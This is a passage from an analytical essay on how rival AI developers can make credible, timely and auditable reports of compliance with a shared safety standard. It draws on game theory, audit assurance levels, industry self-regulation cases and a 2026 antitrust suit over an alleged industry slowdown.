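A developer can be more convincing if it does something that a developer planning to violate the standard would avoid. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this idea in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), which explains how states that want to cooperate can persuade others to trust them. One of his main cases is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million troops. An aggressive government would have been reluctant to give up so much strength, so Western governments had some reason to revise their opinion of him.

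A signal can be expensive and still not show whether a developer is trustworthy. Suppose A doesn't know whether B would comply if A did, or would violate alone and get 5, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Gaining A's trust would raise a trustworthy B's payoff from 2 to 4, so it would spend up to 2 to gain that trust. An untrustworthy B's payoff would rise from 2 to 5, so it would spend up to 3. A therefore couldn't tell from a large donation to safety research which kind of B it faced, because an untrustworthy B would be willing to donate more.

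For A to believe the signal, sending it must lower an untrustworthy developer's payoff more than a trustworthy one's. Admitting outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do, might lower a trustworthy B's payoff by 1 through lost secrecy but an untrustworthy B's by 4, because the evaluators would probably discover its violation. The trustworthy B would be left with 3, more than the 2 it gets without A's trust. The untrustworthy B would be left with 1, so it would keep the evaluators out. If lost secrecy lowered a trustworthy B's payoff by more than 2, however, it would keep them out too, and A could not tell the two apart.

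By the same reasoning, a postponed release may be a weak signal. A company gives up a lot by delaying a finished model but almost nothing if the model was not ready, and rivals can't easily tell which is the case.

### When silence counts as bad news

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will do so even if no law requires it. The same argument can be applied to a safety standard. Suppose developers' compliance scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer can either prove its score at no cost or say nothing, but cannot publish a false score. If no one published, rivals would assume each developer had the average score of 50, so every developer above 50 would publish. Rivals would then assume that the silent ones averaged 25, and every developer above 25 would publish. This continues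 until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish.

Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, apply similar reasoning to weapons inspections. Suppose a major power would attack a smaller country only out of fear of its weapons. If the smaller country has none, it will let inspectors confirm this, so the major power can conclude from a refusal that the country is armed. But the smaller country may not know whether the major power fears its weapons or wants its natural resources. Proof that the country is unarmed would reassure a fearful power but encourage a greedy one to attack, so the country may refuse inspection whether or not it is armed. Similarly, a developer that has slowed down to comply might not disclose this if one rival would respond by slowing down and another by trying to overtake it.

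Silence is also harder to interpret when disclosure has drawbacks for the developer. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, suppose that a developer's reward equals the score its rivals attribute to it, and that proving the score reduces the reward by 10. Developers below 20 will then say nothing. A developer at exactly 20 would be left with 10 if it proved its score, and rivals would attribute 10 to it anyway if it stayed silent, since that is the average score of silent developers. For an AI company, the main drawback of proof may be that it reveals secrets. Giving the details only to a government, as Belfield suggests for security, would limit this exposure but prove nothing to rivals.

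Vague standards cause a different problem, because a developer that has done very little may still be able to truthfully report that it complied. If a standard requires "appropriate" testing, a company that tested its model for a day and one that tested for three months can both say they complied. Grossman and Milgrom's argument assumes that nobody can lie, but these truthful reports wouldn't show rivals which company had tested more.

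Developers that choose their own measures can choose ones they expect to pass. SB 53 lets them write their own safety frameworks, and the Seoul commitments let them set their own risk thresholds. Careful and careless companies may then publish clean reports at nearly the same rate, in which case a clean report hardly changes anyone's belief about how careful a company is.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found systemic opacity in key areas, including safety practices and testing before release. This suggests that silence did not reliably count as bad news, since AI companies would otherwise have disclosed a great deal before the law required it. The report recommended independent checks on companies' safety claims as well as more publication.

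The chemical industry offers a longer record of what happens when nobody checks companies' claims to follow a standard. In 1988, four years after the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, the American industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes for its members. For years the programme did not require outside audits or effectively penalise members that fell short. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used government data on toxic chemical releases to compare members with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly.

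Anyone who took membership as a sign of a cleaner company would have been misled. Dirty companies did not necessarily join to deceive people, since taking part was a condition of belonging to the association and they may have had other reasons to belong. The codes also covered more than toxic releases. The association later required outside certification.

### What an auditor can add

An audit makes a clean report more believable by making it harder for violators to obtain one. How much harder depends on what the auditor can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this.

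| Level | What the auditor has | What it can catch | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Weeks or a few months, access to one system through its ordinary interface, some internal information | Obvious gaps in safeguards, dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment |
| **AAL-2** | Several months, internal records, interviews with staff | Negligence, selective reporting of test results | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
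| **AAL-3** | Years, full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| **AAL-4** | Continuous checks that extend to the hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An auditor at AAL-1 largely takes the company's statements at face value. Such an audit could sharply reduce the number of clean reports from careless companies but would do little to stop a company determined to deceive. If Chayes and Chayes are right that most failures to comply are not deliberate, a modest audit may reassure many rivals. A rival that suspects deliberate cheating would want much more, and Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

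Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. These are small sums for the companies, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The two highest levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-4 might be possible by late 2027 if serious investment began soon, and that it might be needed to verify cooperation between the United States and China. Until AAL-4 is feasible, no audit could give Amodei the assurance about Chinese developers that his condition would require.

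Companies change their models and safeguards so often that even a sound audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. They also want auditors to assume the worst if a company refuses access without good reason. This would turn Grossman and Milgrom's argument into a professional rule, which would be easier to apply when a company refuses a specific request from an auditor than when it is generally silent.

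Because the White House Accord does not prescribe a single testing method, one signatory could buy three weeks of testing and another a year of open access, and both could truthfully say they had an auditor. Rivals would need to know the level of the audit as well as its result.

Rivals would also need to know whether the auditor had any reason to investigate thoroughly. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) extends Han and colleagues' model of a race between developers by adding auditors. A good auditor catches a violator 60 per cent of the time but spends so much on tools and staff that it makes a loss of 1. A poor auditor catches nobody and breaks even. Companies can see which kind they have before they decide whether to develop safely, but the government cannot tell the two kinds apart.

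If the government offers auditors a bounty for every violator they catch, a company with a good auditor complies, so the auditor earns no bounties and still bears its costs. A company with a poor auditor violates the standard and isn't caught. In the long run, almost no auditor in the model invests in being good, and companies behave as they would without auditing.

Bova recommends paying all auditors in advance and taking the money back from those that miss a violation. With a payment of 1.2, a good auditor whose clients comply makes a profit of 0.2, while a poor auditor whose clients violate ends up with nothing. Many auditors in the model then choose to be good, but some become complacent once companies are behaving well. The scheme depends on the government discovering violations that the auditor missed. This may be possible after a public incident, but it would be hard for violations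 that have not yet caused harm.

Companies in this model comply because an auditor can slow down a violator it catches. Auditor quality also affects what rivals believe. In the example at the start of this section, if violators had a good auditor, 40 per cent of them would still obtain clean reports, just below the break-even rate of 45 per cent. A clean report would raise A's belief to 0.69, and A would comply. If half of the violators had poor auditors and A could not tell which, 70 per cent would obtain clean reports. A clean report would then raise A's belief to only 0.56, and A would not comply even if the report came from a good auditor.

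Certifying auditors could solve this problem if poor auditors could not get certified. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI certifies auditors instead, those auditors will examine the companies that founded it, among others.

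## Public reports compared with confidential ones

Suppose an auditor finds that developers A and B have both complied with the standard, and tells each of them in confidence about the other. A now knows that B complied last quarter. But A has to decide whether to comply next quarter, and what B does then will depend on what B expects of A. If A isn't sure that the auditor also told B, it has to allow for the chance that B will stop complying because it doubts that A will comply. Even if A knows that B was told, B may not know that A knows this. Announcing the results to both developers in the same room would remove all these doubts by making the results common knowledge, which means that both developers know them, both know that both know them, and so on.

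### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) how much damage such doubts can do in theory. In a version of his game with two developers, A and B, the danger from the next generation of models is equally likely to be mild or serious. If it is mild, each developer does better by violating the standard whatever the other does. If it is serious, they are in the assurance game with a critical belief of 2/3. Only A learns which it is. If the danger is serious, A's computer sends B a message, B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, which ends the exchange. On average nine messages get through, yet neither developer ever complies.

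When B has received no message, either the danger is mild, which happens in 50 out of 100 cases, or it is serious but A's first message was lost, which happens in 5. Mild danger is ten times as likely, so B violates the standard.

Suppose A knows that the danger is serious and has sent its first message, but has received no confirmation. Out of 100 such messages, 10 would fail to reach B, and 9 of B's 90 confirmations would fail to reach A. The chance that B heard nothing and will violate is therefore 10 in 19, so the chance that B complies is at most 47 per cent. This is well short of 2/3, so A violates too. If B has received one message but no reply to its confirmation, it makes the same calculation about A and also violates. The same reasoning applies however many messages arrive. A more reliable network doesn't help, because when no reply comes, the last message is always slightly more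 likely to have failed than the reply to it.

Rubinstein found it hard to imagine that a player with 17 messages on the screen would still hold back. The confirmations also cause much of the problem. If A sent a single message and B's computer sent no confirmations, A would be 90 per cent sure that B had received the message, and both could comply on that basis. They could also comply in the original game if their critical belief were below 47 per cent. Private reports may therefore be good enough for two developers that have agreed in advance which message they will act on. Relying on them is harder for six developers, who form 15 pairs, because each would have to guess what the members of the other pairs had told one another.

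People do seem to respond to the difference between shared and common knowledge. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues had participants choose between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a larger one, which they earned only if the partner also chose to work together. Participants tried to work together more often when a loudspeaker had announced the opportunity to everyone than when each had only learned that the other knew about it.

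### Public events

The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that ceremonies, rallies and televised events help people coordinate because everyone who attends can see that others are attending. One of his examples is the 1984 Super Bowl advertisement that introduced Apple's Macintosh. The computer was incompatible with existing machines, so it was a better purchase if many other people bought one. Viewers knew that millions of others were watching. Chwe also found that advertisers of such products were willing to pay more per viewer to appear on the most popular programmes.

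Many compliance reports are published without becoming common knowledge among developers. If a company mentions on page 150 of a technical document that it skipped a test, another developer may read it but can't be sure that a third has. Reports would come much closer to common knowledge, even with no added information, if all developers released them on the same day, in the same format and with a one-page summary.

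The rules also need to be common knowledge. Nolan (2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House went over its framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it, and that smaller developers objected. A developer that hasn't seen the framework can't tell what a rival did to satisfy it, so developers that have seen it can't count on that developer to respond to a report that a rival passed.

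### When a public report is wrong

Common knowledge also makes a mistaken report more harmful. *Social Value of Public Information* (Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, 2002) studies people who want to act correctly and also to act like everyone else. Suppose each developer wants to test its models for as long as the danger warrants, but cares equally about keeping its testing time close to its rivals'. The danger warrants 50 days. The developers' private estimates vary but average 50 days, while a public report mistakenly gives 20. Each developer considers the report exactly as reliable as its own estimate.

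If the developers cared only about the danger, they would give the report and their own estimates equal weight, and would test for 35 days on average. But each developer knows that its rivals have read the report and can't see their private estimates, so the report is the better guide to what they will do. In Morris and Shin's model, developers therefore give the report two thirds of the weight, and average testing falls to 30 days. Errors in the private estimates largely cancel out across the industry, but the error in the report does not.

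This is a weak argument against publishing compliance reports. Lars Svensson pointed out in a 2006 reply that making a public report slightly more accurate can do harm in the model only if private information is more than eight times as precise as the report. AI developers probably know far too little about one another for that. The model also assumes that acting alike has no value for the group as a whole, but under a shared safety standard it can be worth a great deal. However, a published mistake does affect everyone at once, as it does in the model. An auditor who wrongly tells A in confidence that B cheated may cause A to stop complying, while publishing the same mistake may cause every developer that was relying on B to stop.

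### What a report gives away

Even an accurate report may reveal too much. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this risk is why states seldom agree to limit their weapons. A state will accept limits only if it can monitor its rival's forces closely enough to be confident of compliance, but the same information may show where those forces are weak and how to attack them. They find this problem in the inspections of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the competition between great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War.

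The same problem can arise between A and B. Suppose that with any report detailed enough to raise A's belief above 2/3, B would lose more by revealing secrets than it would gain from mutual compliance. Then the two can't reach mutual compliance by reporting, although both want it.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about an agreement between states not to build superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian uses of AI and separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors could look for one without seeing much else. A company whose most advanced model is also its main product would not have this advantage, since proving it had tested the model properly could expose its training methods and other trade secrets. The problem is even clearer for security, because a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights, the numbers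 that make up a trained model, could reassure rivals but also help someone steal the weights.

A common proposal is to give the details to a body that can keep them secret and publish only a summary. The Seoul commitments and the EU code both work roughly like this. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more elaborate division. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive information, such as the computing power, data and methods behind current and upcoming training runs. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive information about risks and safeguards, including test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, near misses, and failures of a company's own review procedures.

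Developers would receive this information only if they contributed their own. This rule is meant to prevent free-riding. It would also let members assume that they had all received the same reports, which would bring the reports closer to common knowledge. Kolt and colleagues admit that the two categories overlap. For instance, the latest methods for making a model behave as intended can serve as a safeguard and also contribute to the model's capabilities. Kolt and colleagues illustrate the boundary with examples from cybersecurity and biosecurity but don't define it precisely.

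When rivals see only a summary, they have to trust whoever wrote it. An American developer might accept an American agency's word about another American company, but a Chinese developer probably would not, and an American developer is just as likely to doubt a Chinese agency's word about a Chinese company. Along with the verdict, the summary should at least give the version of the standard and the date and depth of the examination.

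### Ratings behind closed doors

The American nuclear industry keeps detailed safety ratings from the public while making them common knowledge among the companies. Joseph Rees describes the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his study of the plant operators' Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's inspection teams, which include staff on loan from other operators, grade each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and report to its owner in confidence. INPO then shows everyone's grades to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, so an executive whose plant has done badly knows that everyone else in the room has seen the grade.

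The operators have reason to care about one another's grades because they believe a serious accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry. Their mutual insurer also considers the grades. Secrecy is meant to keep plant staff candid with the inspectors. When a public interest group sued the federal nuclear regulator for reports INPO had given it in confidence, an appeals court ruled for the regulator in 1992, reasoning that disclosure could stop companies from volunteering such information.

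Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the years after INPO's creation, but federal regulation also became stricter, so we can't credit the confidential ratings with all the improvement. Peer pressure also had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board bluntly that its management was to blame, and the company's top executives left the following year. Rees's account supports Askell and colleagues' suggestion that INPO owes some of its influence to the regulator.

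The leading AI developers are few enough to do the same at the regular meetings planned under the White House Accord. But power companies mostly served separate territories when INPO began, so none could use a neighbour's poor grade to take its customers. AI developers sell to the same customers, so one that learned in a private meeting that a rival's next model had failed a safety test could rush out its own model to take advantage. Or it could stop hurrying and release a worse product later at the same price.

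### When transparency helps competitors at their customers' expense

Danish concrete producers seem to have used information about one another in this second way. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began collecting and publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping to encourage competition. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard report in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that average prices for the published grades rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year. They found that neither an economic upturn nor a capacity shortage explained much of the increase. They argue that publication weakened competition by giving producers less reason to offer discounts. A producer can win customers with a secret discount before its rivals respond, but if they can see the discount they will soon match it.

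If this explanation is right, the producers were cooperating conditionally, and each kept its prices up because it could see the others doing so. The case is therefore some evidence that reports on named companies can sustain restraint, even without an explicit agreement. It also shows that the companies may benefit from the restraint while their customers pay higher prices. With a safety standard, the public may gain more from a delayed release than customers lose, but a competition authority would need some way to tell a delay for testing from one that merely suits the companies.

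Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could see a promise among competing AI companies to slow development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions, including one for joint research, offer only partial protection.

Some kinds of safety information are legally safer to share than others. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful template for AI, but notes that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate their pace of development, their models' capabilities or their release dates. A report that B has run the required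 security tests would be fairly close to the sharing the agencies described in 2014, but a report that B has kept its promise to postpone a model would not.

Confidential exchanges may carry more antitrust risk than publication, as Belfield warned. In recent cases about software that sets prices for competing sellers, two federal appeals courts asked whether the software pooled the sellers' non-public information, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). European authorities can pursue companies for exchanging information without proving a formal agreement. The appeals cases concern prices, which safety reports need not mention. Even so, a private meeting at which AI executives compared their progress would be harder to defend than public reports.

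Publicity creates a legal risk because a public conditional promise can look like an offer, and a rival's public reply can look like an acceptance. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also called xAI) in federal court in California. The plaintiffs, who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make the subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They are seeking triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

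The complaint, Buist v. Anthropic, relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that it describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs' main evidence of coordination is thus the openness that Chwe thought useful for achieving it. They accept that development should slow down and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they object that the companies' plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

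Amodei had expected an antitrust problem. His essay asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan explains that the complaint cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as evidence of intent.

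The court has not decided whether there was an agreement. In October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge has since refused to separate the company from the others (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't settle whether the companies broke the law.

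The waiver had made little progress by then. By early October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the established companies from newcomers. In September Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, had similarly said that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection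 at all.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety. He has offered to meet any leading AI developer with a specific concern, and Mondaq notes that the department is reportedly considering new guidance. In July 2026 the department also relaunched a programme that lets companies describe a plan and ask whether the department would challenge them. But in August it withdrew a letter it had issued to a company in 1987. In *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, Lent and Schwartz (2026) take this as a sign of how limited such guidance can be. A favourable letter would state only the department's intentions, and subscribers could still sue.

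## How delay in reporting weakens mutual restraint

The reporting lag is the time between a developer's action and its rivals learning of it. If developer B breaks the standard in January and developer A learns of it in July, A has kept complying for six months while B has not. Fudenberg and Koh's two 2026 papers study how long this lag can be before mutual restraint breaks down, but they consider different kinds of news. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm waits to hear that its rival has stopped, so a lag delays reassurance. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm watches for signs that its rival has sped up, so a lag weakens deterrence.

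### Stopping for good

The two firms in *Racing to Ruin* develop at the same fixed speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never resume. The risk of a disaster that ruins both depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. This risk disappears once both have stopped, because it comes only from building new systems.

To illustrate how far such a race goes, suppose a firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 a year when it develops and shrinks at a rate of 0.3 a year when its rival does. A year of development by one firm alone then raises its profit by 65 per cent and lowers its rival's by 26 per cent. If both develop for a year, each firm's profit rises by 22 per cent. Suppose also that the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives, starts at 0.1 a year and doubles about every 21 months.

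If the firms could bind themselves to stop together, they would stop after about 1.7 years, when the hazard reaches 0.2 and cancels out the growth in their profits. But they are in a prisoner's dilemma at that point, because if one firm stopped, the other would gain by continuing alone, with its profit growing at 0.5 a year. After about four years the hazard reaches 0.5, and from then on the firms are in an assurance game, because each would rather stop than continue alone.

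If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the four-year point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, because the rival would have no reason to continue alone. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a limit of this kind holds in every equilibrium. They add that the argument extends to more than two firms, because each firm that stops can count on the remaining firms to notice and stop too.

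However, the limit is not safe. In this example, the chance of a disaster before the firms stop is 63 per cent, compared with 22 per cent if they had stopped after 1.7 years. Immediate news lets the firms cooperate in the assurance game, but it does not solve the prisoner's dilemma that comes before it.

### When news of a stop is slow

Now suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. To isolate the effect of the delay, we hold the hazard constant at 1 a year, which is high enough that each firm wants to stop if the other does. The firms discount future profits at 0.3 a year, and we measure every outcome in years of a firm's current profit.

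If both firms stop racing now, each gets 3.33. If both race forever, each gets 0.91, because disaster will probably end their profits soon. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.63, since it faces the same danger and falls behind. If the rival stops when it learns that the first firm has stopped, the first firm gets 1.67 when the news takes a year on average to arrive, but only 0.78 when it takes ten years.

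Because 0.78 is less than 0.91, a firm facing a ten-year delay will race if it expects its rival to race until it hears something. The rival reasons the same way, so both can race until disaster strikes. With these numbers, this can happen whenever the average delay exceeds 5.3 years. If the hazard were 0.6 a year, the limit would be 2.7 years. Firms can tolerate slower news when the danger is greater, because racing forever is then worse.

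When news is slow, the firms could race forever, but they could also stop together if each expected the other to stop. When news is faster than the limit, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example. They may still stop late, because each would rather stop second and have a small lead. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news is fast enough, the expected overrun shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

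### When faster reports do harm

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would stop once it heard the news. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be "crazy", meaning it will never stop, whatever it hears. This might be a developer that does not believe in the danger. In the model, trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

With the numbers above and an average delay of three years, a firm with less than 16 per cent trust in its rival will never stop, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 16 and 61 per cent, rational firms may stop together immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects. Above 61 per cent, they can still stop together, and the chance that they race forever falls as trust rises, to at most 3 per cent at 90 per cent trust.

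Faster news does not move firms steadily towards restraint. The table shows a firm's expected payoffs, again in years of current profit, when its trust in its rival is 20 per cent. In the columns for stopping on an agreed date and for waiting, we assume that a rational rival stops on that date. In the column for stopping first, we assume that a rational rival races until it hears of the stop.

| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for news that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Both race forever |
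|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3 years** | 1.17 | 1.10 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| **1 year** | 1.17 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| **3 months** | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.01 | 0.91 |

With a three-year reporting delay, a firm does better to stop on the agreed date than to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. Waiting keeps it from being the only one to stop, but if the rival has stopped, the waiting firm endangers them both until it finds out. Three years of that danger is worse than the risk of stopping alone, so both firms stop on time and the agreement holds.

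With a one-year delay, each firm does better to wait for the other to stop, because the dangerous period is shorter. Neither will stop first, since 0.83 is less than 0.91, so the agreement fails and they race until disaster. At this level of trust, this happens in every equilibrium when the average delay is between about 7 and 18 months.

With a three-month delay, stopping first becomes better than racing forever, because a rational rival will soon hear and follow. This restores some restraint, but one firm has to go first, because the firms still cannot rely on an agreed date when each would rather wait. Two rational firms could still have up to a 47 per cent chance of racing forever. Fudenberg and Koh plot the same reversal for other values, although the discount rate they use there is lower than their own assumptions allow.

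This is a weak reason to keep reports slow. The harm arises only when trust is low, and it is greater in the model because firms cannot resume development. A developer that could restart if its rivals failed to stop would lose less by stopping on the agreed date, and so have less reason to wait. Fudenberg and Koh have not yet solved that version of the game. The result is more relevant to steps that are hard to reverse, such as publishing a safety method that rivals can copy or cancelling an order for a data centre.

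### Hidden progress when firms can slow down and resume

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can choose any speed from zero to full speed and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in safety research, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. Disaster can happen only while the most advanced deployed system is above the threshold. Firms are pacing when they develop at speed *g* and stay exactly on the threshold, where they face no risk.

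Each firm keeps a new system internal for a lag of *L* years before deploying it. During the lag, the system earns no profit and creates no risk, and the rival cannot see it. To deter cheating, each firm paces as long as everything it sees is consistent with the other firm pacing, and races forever once it sees anything else.

Suppose *g* is 0.5, the lag *L* is one year, and A secretly starts racing in January 2030. B notices nothing until January 2031, when A deploys the first systems from its faster work. B then races too, but its faster work does not reach customers until January 2032. By then A has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), or half a year of full-speed development, and it keeps that lead for as long as the race lasts. With the earlier profit figures, this lead makes A's profit 16 per cent higher than if the firms were level.

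Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4 shows when the prospect of such a lead makes pacing impossible. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's development lowers it, and λ the hazard above the threshold. If the hazard is constant there, the three cases are:

- When λ is less than (1 − *g*)(α − β), pacing cannot be an equilibrium at any lag.
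- When λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β) but less than (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than a limit, *L*\*.
- When λ is at least (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium at every lag.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If only one races, its profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)α. Racing is therefore worthwhile below the lower boundary even if the rival responds at once, and not worthwhile above the upper boundary even if a pacing rival never responds. Restraint depends on timely news of a rival's conduct only between the two boundaries.

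When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. The first case applies if the effective hazard is below the lower boundary, and the third applies if it is at or above the upper one. The middle case also requires that the actual hazard never reach the upper boundary, so the proposition doesn't cover some situations in which the effective hazard is moderate but the actual hazard eventually becomes very high.

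Joint racing is also an equilibrium, however long the reporting lag. A firm whose rival is racing cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival's more advanced systems determine how great the danger is. Prompt reports can therefore make pacing possible, but each firm will pace only if it expects the other to do so.

### How long a lag is too long

With the same profit rates as before (α = 0.5 and β = 0.3), a discount rate *r* of 0.3 a year and a safety speed *g* of 0.5, the lower boundary for the hazard is 0.10 a year and the upper boundary is 0.25. Permanent pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), which is 5 years of current profit.

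The value of cheating, *B*(*L*), has two parts. One is what the cheating firm earns before its rival responds, and the other is what it earns once both are racing:

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−*kL*))/*k* + e^(−*kL*)/*m*

Here *k* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ, and *m* = *r* − α + β + λ. Pacing holds while *B*(*L*) is at most 5.

At a hazard of 0.15, *k* is 0.10 and *m* is 0.25, so *B*(*L*) simplifies to 10 − 6e^(−0.1*L*). With no lag, cheating is worth 4, and the firm prefers to pace. With a one-year lag it is worth 4.57, still less than 5. With a two-year lag it is worth 5.09, so the firm cheats. The break-even point is a lag of about 1.8 years. The same calculation for other hazards gives these limits:

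| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster in a year above the threshold | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|
| **0.08** | 8% | None, since firms race even with immediate news |
| **0.12** | 11% | 0.7 years |
| **0.15** | 14% | 1.8 years |
| **0.20** | 18% | 4.6 years |
| **0.25** | 22% | No limit |

These figures illustrate the model and are not estimates for AI companies. They also depend heavily on quantities that nobody knows. If safety advanced at 40 per cent of full speed instead of 50, the limit at a hazard of 0.15 would fall from 1.8 years to 0.8. At 60 per cent it would rise to 4.2 years. The calculation does show that a lag of a few months could be harmless or could end an agreement, depending on the conditions.

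### Reports that arrive with the product

When a developer issues a report at a model's release, rivals learn about a system that the developer may have had for a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). If the developer has meanwhile begun work on a successor, the report will not show how far that work has gone. Even an honest and complete report on the released model may therefore come too late to help rivals pace their development.

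The lag could become much longer. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what companies would do with models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. If a company never releases its best model, a rule that requires a report at release will never produce a report on that model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing would then survive only if the danger were great enough to deter a firm without any response from its rival.

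Changing the rule to cover internal use would help only if companies could not avoid it by calling the use something else. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that current rules do not clearly separate exempt research from regulated deployment, so systems in everyday use inside a company may escape them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that outsiders know particularly little about internally deployed systems.

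Reports at fixed intervals would avoid the problem of deciding what counts as deployment. Suppose developers report on their internal development every quarter, and each report takes two months to prepare. A violation that begins on the first day of a quarter will stay hidden for five months. With annual reports that take as long to prepare, it could stay hidden for fourteen months. In the example above, the longest tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.12 is about eight months, so quarterly reports would be frequent enough but annual reports would not.

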